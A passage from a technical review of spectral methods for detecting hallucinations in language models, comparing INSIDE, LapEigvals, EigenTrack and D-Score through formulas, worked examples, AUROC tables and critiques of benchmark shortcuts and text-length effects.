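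These detection rates are much higher than an AUROC near 0.7 would allow, and the labels probably explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues label a question as normal only if at least 18 of the 20 sampled answers match the reference. If the samples disagree, several must be wrong, so the question almost automatically counts as a hallucination. This rule gives an advantage to detectors that measure disagreement between samples. The rule also makes the task different from checking a single answer, because a question with 17 correct answers out of 20 counts as a hallucination.

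The experiments do not test the procedure's guarantee on false alarms either. The researchers adjusted the thresholds until the false-alarm rate was 10%, instead of using the stricter ones from the theory. They also note that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for a strong guarantee.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) applies hypothesis testing to a single answer. Its Calibrated Entropy Score combines the average and the maximum of the token entropies, so one very uncertain token can affect the score even in a long, otherwise confident answer. The method compares this combined value with a reference distribution, which puts scores from different models on the same scale and provides formal limits on errors. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, it did better than the other single-pass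 methods that don't use hidden activations, and it showed no statistically significant difference from methods that sample several answers.

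## Spectral detectors of hallucination

Methods that detect hallucinations, like spectral methods for images, compute eigenvalues or singular values from many different matrices. The matrix may hold several answers to one question, the attention weights behind one answer, or the activations for a single text. Large eigenvalues can therefore indicate disagreement between answers in one detector and something different in another.

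### INSIDE: ten answers to one question

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same idea as semantic entropy, that a model tends to change its answer when it is guessing. Its detector has the model answer a question ten times and represents each answer by the hidden vector of its last token, taken from a layer halfway through the network. This vector, called an embedding, is meant to capture the answer's meaning.

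The detector subtracts from each embedding the average of its own numbers and computes the inner product of every pair. For K answers, this gives a K × K matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K. The suspicion score is

EigenScore = (1/K) Σ log(λᵢ + α)

The constant α = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite when an eigenvalue is zero. This EigenScore is a different method from the diffusion-model detector of the same name. The table shows EigenScore values for three answers whose centred embeddings have length 1. "Unrelated" answers have perpendicular embeddings.

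| Answers | Eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| All three identical | 3, 0, 0 | −4.24 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 2, 1, 0 | −2.07 |
| All three unrelated | 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

Semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers mean the same thing, while EigenScore can measure partial similarity. Both miss errors that the model repeats, because ten identical false answers get the lowest possible hallucination score.

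Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem with a technique adapted from ReAct and similar OOD detectors. They clip each activation near the end of the network to a range that excludes the highest and lowest 0.2% of its values over 3,000 earlier tokens. In four tests, clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012. These gains are too small to show that clipping catches many repeated errors.

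The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-7B on four sets of questions. CoQA and SQuAD include passages with the questions, while the other two test what the model learned in training.

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.517 | 0.451 | 0.643 | 0.668 |
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
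| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

Chen and colleagues included the energy score to see whether an OOD detector would work, and it performed worst on every dataset. EigenScore clearly performed best on CoQA and SQuAD. On TriviaQA, where most answers are only one or two words, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore and needed one generated answer instead of ten.

Later tests were less favourable. *The Illusion of Progress* used a language model to judge which answers were correct. With a Llama model, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 0.747 over three question sets, compared with 0.784 for perplexity. Perplexity led even on SQuAD, by 0.758 to 0.733.

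*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 detectors, including INSIDE, using 500 answers from RAGTruth, a fifth of them held out for testing. All the detectors had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than guessing. With only 100 test answers, the standard error is about 0.06, so the test could have missed a weak signal, but probably not one as strong as the AUROC of 0.8 originally reported for INSIDE.

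### LapEigvals: attention maps as graphs

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak et al., 2025) uses a model's attention weights to look for hallucinations. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads. At each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. The weights form the head's attention map A, a matrix with one row per token.

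LapEigvals treats tokens as the nodes of a graph and attention weights as the links between them. The graph's Laplacian is L = D − A, where A is the matrix of attention weights and D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the average attention each token receives from itself and all later tokens.

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so every entry of L above the diagonal is zero, and the eigenvalues of L are its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus its attention to itself, so the detector can calculate it directly, without an eigendecomposition.

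Suppose an attention map has three rows: (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The second token receives attention of 0.4 from itself and 0.6 from the third token, an average of 0.5. Subtracting the 0.4 it receives from itself gives an eigenvalue of 0.1. The same calculation gives eigenvalues of −0.4 for the first token and 0 for the third.

LapEigvals takes up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from each head in every layer, compresses them all into 512 numbers, and feeds these to a logistic regression trained on labelled answers. It is therefore a probe, and like other probes it can lose accuracy on new data. When Binkowski and colleagues trained it on one question set and tested it on another, the drops were comparable to those of other attention-based probes.

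With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.791 on SQuAD to 0.889 on TriviaQA. A probe on the attention map's own eigenvalues, which are each token's attention to itself, reached 0.843 on TriviaQA. The attention a token receives from later tokens therefore adds useful information.

Binkowski and colleagues suspected that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. Laplacian eigenvalues can reveal bottlenecks in ordinary graphs, but in this method they depend only on how much attention each token receives and on its attention to itself. Two attention maps that match on these quantities have the same eigenvalues, even if they link tokens differently. The good results show that these attention statistics help detect hallucinations, but not that bottlenecks are the reason.

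### Spectral entropy

Several detectors measure how evenly the eigenvalues share the total variance. Spectral entropy does this by treating the shares as probabilities:

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

Entropy is low when a few directions dominate and rises as the variance spreads more evenly. Three eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.64. Eigenvalues of 3, 3 and 4 give 1.09, close to the maximum of log 3, or 1.10.

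Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of directions, about 1.9 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same calculation on singular values to estimate how many different meanings a set of embeddings contains.

### EigenTrack: a sliding window of activations

EigenTrack, the detector of Ettori and colleagues, follows a single answer while the model writes it:

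1. At each new token, it joins the activations from several layers into one long vector.
2. It stacks the vectors of the last N tokens into a matrix with N rows.
3. It computes the matrix's singular values σᵢ and converts them to eigenvalues λᵢ = σᵢ²/N.
4. It summarizes the eigenvalues in 22 statistics. These include the sum of the largest ones, the ratios between neighbouring ones, the spectral entropy and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law for pure noise.
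5. A small recurrent network reads the statistics and combines them with a memory of the earlier windows. It outputs the probability that something is wrong.
6. The window moves forward by one token, and the process repeats.

The recurrent network is the only part that needs training. The best version, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), has a memory of just 16 numbers. Ettori and colleagues found that windows of about 25 to 50 tokens balance accuracy and speed well.

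The table gives AUROCs for the 7B LLaMA model on two tasks: detecting hallucinations and detecting OOD text.

| Hallucination detector | AUROC | OOD detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 0.894 | EigenTrack | 0.924 |
| LapEigvals | 0.871 | ODIN | 0.921 |
| HaloScope | 0.861 | Cosine distance | 0.920 |
| INSIDE | 0.810 | Energy | 0.890 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.809 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.720 |

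Across seven models, EigenTrack's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.941 for hallucinations and from 0.855 to 0.958 for OOD text. On the 7B LLaMA model, the AUROC for hallucinations varied from 0.698 to 0.789 depending on which three statistics EigenTrack used.

### What the OOD comparison leaves open

EigenTrack's AUROC is only 0.003 higher than ODIN's. Even with 1,000 test texts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.006, so the difference is too small to show that EigenTrack is the better detector.

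EigenTrack also had an advantage over the OOD baselines because it alone learned from labelled examples of both ID and OOD text. Ettori and colleagues call the comparison fair because they computed every AUROC over all possible thresholds, but this removes only the effect of choosing a threshold. A fairer comparison would be with a simple classifier trained on the same examples, using average activations or even word counts.

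The test is probably easy as well. The ID questions are general-knowledge questions from WebQuestions, and the OOD questions come from EurLex, a collection of European Union legal texts. The two sets differ in vocabulary and style, so a trained detector could separate them by those differences without measuring unfamiliarity. Ettori and colleagues assume that EurLex was not in the models' training data, but EU law is freely available online.

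Ettori describes a test of LLaVA, a model that also accepts images, in which the ID prompts asked for a description of a photo and the OOD prompts were legal questions. LLaVA's AUROC of 0.958, the highest of all, may partly reflect this difference in task.

### What counts as a hallucination

The hallucination comparison is more even in one respect, because LapEigvals, like EigenTrack, learns from labels. EigenTrack leads LapEigvals by 0.023. It leads INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT by more, but those gaps are less informative because neither method uses labels.

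The main weakness is how the researchers produced the hallucinations. They paired each passage with either its real question or an unrelated one written by an 8B LLaMA model. They treated answers to the real questions as factual and answers to the unrelated ones as hallucinated, and used another language model to check them. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026), which summarizes a thesis on the same work, describes replacing half of the questions with ones the passage can't answer.

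If the passage is about a football club and the question is about volcanoes, the mismatch exists before the model answers. A detector can do well by recognising this mismatch, without learning to tell true answers from false ones when the question suits the passage. Such a detector might miss a wrong date in an answer about the club.

The same explanation could account for EigenTrack's early warnings. The detector's AUROC starts near chance, rises most between 8 and 16 tokens and changes little after about 32. Ettori concludes that signs of hallucination appear in the activations before they appear in the text. But activations that reflect an unanswerable question would also produce an early rise in AUROC.

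Similar shortcuts have affected other tests. Hussain and Kantarcioglu point out that prompts from HaluEval, the benchmark EigenTrack's test builds on, normally contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer. Comparing the wording of the two answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model's activations. EigenTrack's pipeline avoids this flaw because the model writes its own answers, but the unrelated questions create another shortcut.

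### The noise baseline for 50 tokens

EigenTrack compares its eigenvalues with the Marchenko–Pastur law, whose shape depends on q, the number of features divided by the number of samples. For a window of 50 tokens and a single layer with 4,096 features, q is about 82, and at most 50 of the 4,096 eigenvalues can be nonzero. For pure noise with a variance of 1, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between about 65 and 101.

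Joining eight layers raises q further, to about 655. The noise eigenvalues then lie between about 605 and 708, so the noise spectrum is almost flat. "Distance from noise" therefore mainly measures how uneven the nonzero eigenvalues are, which spectral entropy already measures without a noise model.

The law also assumes independent samples with zero means, and neither assumption fits neighbouring tokens. If a window of 50 contained only ten different vectors of pure noise, each repeated five times, the nonzero eigenvalues would lie between about 370 and 451, far above 101, and the detector would wrongly classify them as strong patterns.

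These problems hardly affect EigenTrack's AUROC, because the recurrent network can use any statistic that differs between the two groups, whatever it measures. They do affect the interpretation. A window closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law has flatter eigenvalues, but the model's activations have not necessarily become random.

### D-Score: one text's hidden states

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, proposed a simpler detector in July 2026. It runs a text through the model once and puts the hidden vectors of all its tokens, taken from one layer, into a matrix. The score is the number of singular values that are not much smaller than the largest:

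D = the number of singular values σᵢ with σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

For example, if the singular values are 100, 20, 8 and 3 and τ is 10, the cutoff is 10. Two values exceed it, so D is 2. A high D suggests hallucination. The method needs no trained classifier, but users have to choose the layer, τ and the alarm threshold using validation data.

Raimondi and colleagues reason that when a text contradicts something the model has learned, the hidden vectors may represent both the claim and the evidence against it, which would add directions to the matrix. They prove that q new directions raise D by at least q if the new directions are perpendicular to the existing ones, pass the cutoff and are no stronger than the strongest existing direction. The proof does not show that false claims produce such directions, which is the main question.

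D can also change because the method does not subtract the average hidden vector, and that vector can strongly affect the largest singular value. If that value rose from 100 to 250 in the example, the cutoff would rise to 25 and D would fall to 1, even if the other patterns stayed the same.

The table gives AUROCs on FAVA, a set of model-written texts with labelled factual errors, and on the summaries in RAGTruth. Hidden Score is an earlier spectral method that also needs only one pass.

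| Model | FAVA, Hidden Score | FAVA, D-Score | RAGTruth, Hidden Score | RAGTruth, D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.519 | 0.602 |

D-Score did better in all six cases, but its signal is weak, and the figures are for the layer that worked best on each model. A user who had to choose the layer in advance might get worse results. The difference may be small, since many nearby combinations of layer and τ gave similar results on FAVA with Llama-3-8B.

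Raimondi and colleagues also asked the models whether each text contained a hallucination. When they kept only the hallucinated texts that the model had flagged, D-Score's AUROC on FAVA rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama-3-8B but stayed at about 0.63 for Llama-2-7B. The Llama-3-8B result supports the idea that the score is sensitive to errors the model can identify.

### Toward noise or away from it

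Ettori's thesis describes what happens to activations when a model fails in opposite ways. In the literature review, he writes that activations normally resemble high-dimensional noise and that failures produce unusually large eigenvalues and wider gaps. In the EigenTrack paper, Ettori and colleagues write that correct answers have the large eigenvalues and that failures drift toward noise. The thesis chapter on EigenTrack mostly agrees with the paper, but its theoretical part again links failures to a few strong patterns.

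Both accounts concern the covariance of hidden activations, so they can't both be right in general. Some of the other detectors use matrices that are irrelevant to this question, even though they seem to offer evidence for one side or the other.

| Method | What the matrix contains | Reported sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| RankFeat | One image's activations, by channel and position | One unusually strong pattern |
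| INSIDE | Similarities between ten answers | Many sizeable eigenvalues |
| EigenTrack | Activations of recent tokens, from several layers | A flatter spectrum, closer to noise |
| D-Score | Hidden vectors of a whole text, from one layer | Many singular values close to the largest |

LapEigvals is not in the table because its probe learns from labelled answers, separately for each of its 512 inputs, whether a high or low value suggests hallucination.

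INSIDE's eigenvalues measure variation between answers, not within a single answer. If a model gives the same false answer ten times, INSIDE's matrix has one dominant eigenvalue, no matter how the activations vary from token to token within each answer. INSIDE's results therefore support neither of Ettori's accounts.

RankFeat provides some support for both the literature review and the EigenTrack paper, though only for images. OOD images had a larger leading singular value than ID images, which fits the literature review. After Song and colleagues removed the strongest pattern, the remainder was closer to noise for OOD images than for ID images, which fits the EigenTrack paper.

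D-Score is the most relevant comparison because, like EigenTrack, it uses one vector per token. Both methods link hallucinations to variance spread over more directions. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for graphs built from attention. Spectral entropy fell from about 1.2 to 0.7 through the layers for factual text but spiked for false statements such as "Two plus two equals seven". The experiment included only three such statements, and the results varied strongly between runs.

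EigenTrack reports that hallucinated answers in LLaMA-3B had both higher spectral entropy and a higher sum of the largest eigenvalues. These results are hard to reconcile, because higher entropy indicates a flatter spectrum, while Ettori and colleagues take the higher sum to mean that the variance is concentrated in a few directions.

The two findings are compatible if the hallucinated answers had larger activations, because the sum of the largest eigenvalues depends on the size of the activations as well as their concentration. For example, the eigenvalues might be 8, 1 and 1 for a factual answer and 10, 9 and 8 for a hallucinated one. The sum of the two largest rises from 9 to 19, but the largest eigenvalue's share of the total falls from 80% to 37%, and the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.09. Hallucinated answers also had a higher median eigenvalue, which fits this explanation.

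The evidence suggests that hallucination in language models is more likely to appear as a flatter spectrum than as a few outlying eigenvalues. This evidence comes from a test with unrelated questions and from a detector with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67, so other kinds of error could still show the opposite pattern. A spectrum can also be flatter for reasons other than hallucination, such as a text that covers several subjects.

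### Text length

The number of tokens can affect all of these detectors. D-Score can't exceed it, so a ten-token text scores at most 10. Adding a token never lowers any singular value, because the hidden vectors of the earlier tokens stay the same. But it can raise the largest value, which raises the cutoff, so D may not increase. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long, varied or complex texts may score high without being false, and suggest calibrating the detector separately for different lengths.

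Length matters especially on RAGTruth, where Agnimo and colleagues found that longer answers contain more hallucinations. Raimondi and colleagues do not compare D-Score with a token count on the RAGTruth summaries, so we can't tell how much of D-Score's result comes from length.

*The Illusion of Progress* compares EigenScore with measures of answer length. The average length of several sampled answers matched or beat EigenScore on multiple data sets, and the variation in their lengths was also a good sign of hallucination. Measuring length needs no access to the model's activations.

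LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues from each head. Each head has one eigenvalue per token, and the 100 largest of 500 values tend to be higher than the 100 largest of 150, so the probe may learn something about text length. The method also can't use 100 eigenvalues per head on a text with fewer than 100 tokens.

EigenTrack's fixed window avoids part of the problem, except at the start of an answer. Spectral entropy is at most log 8, or about 2.1, with eight tokens, compared with 3.4 for a full window of 30. The recurrent network also processes more windows for longer answers. If answers to unrelated questions tend to differ in length from the others, the network could learn to use that difference.

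Agnimo and colleagues found no consistent relation between text length and the many scores they tested, and concluded that length can't account for the performance of all of them. Comparing hallucinated and correct texts of similar length would show how much of the spectral signal remains. Raimondi and colleagues list such a test as future work for D-Score.
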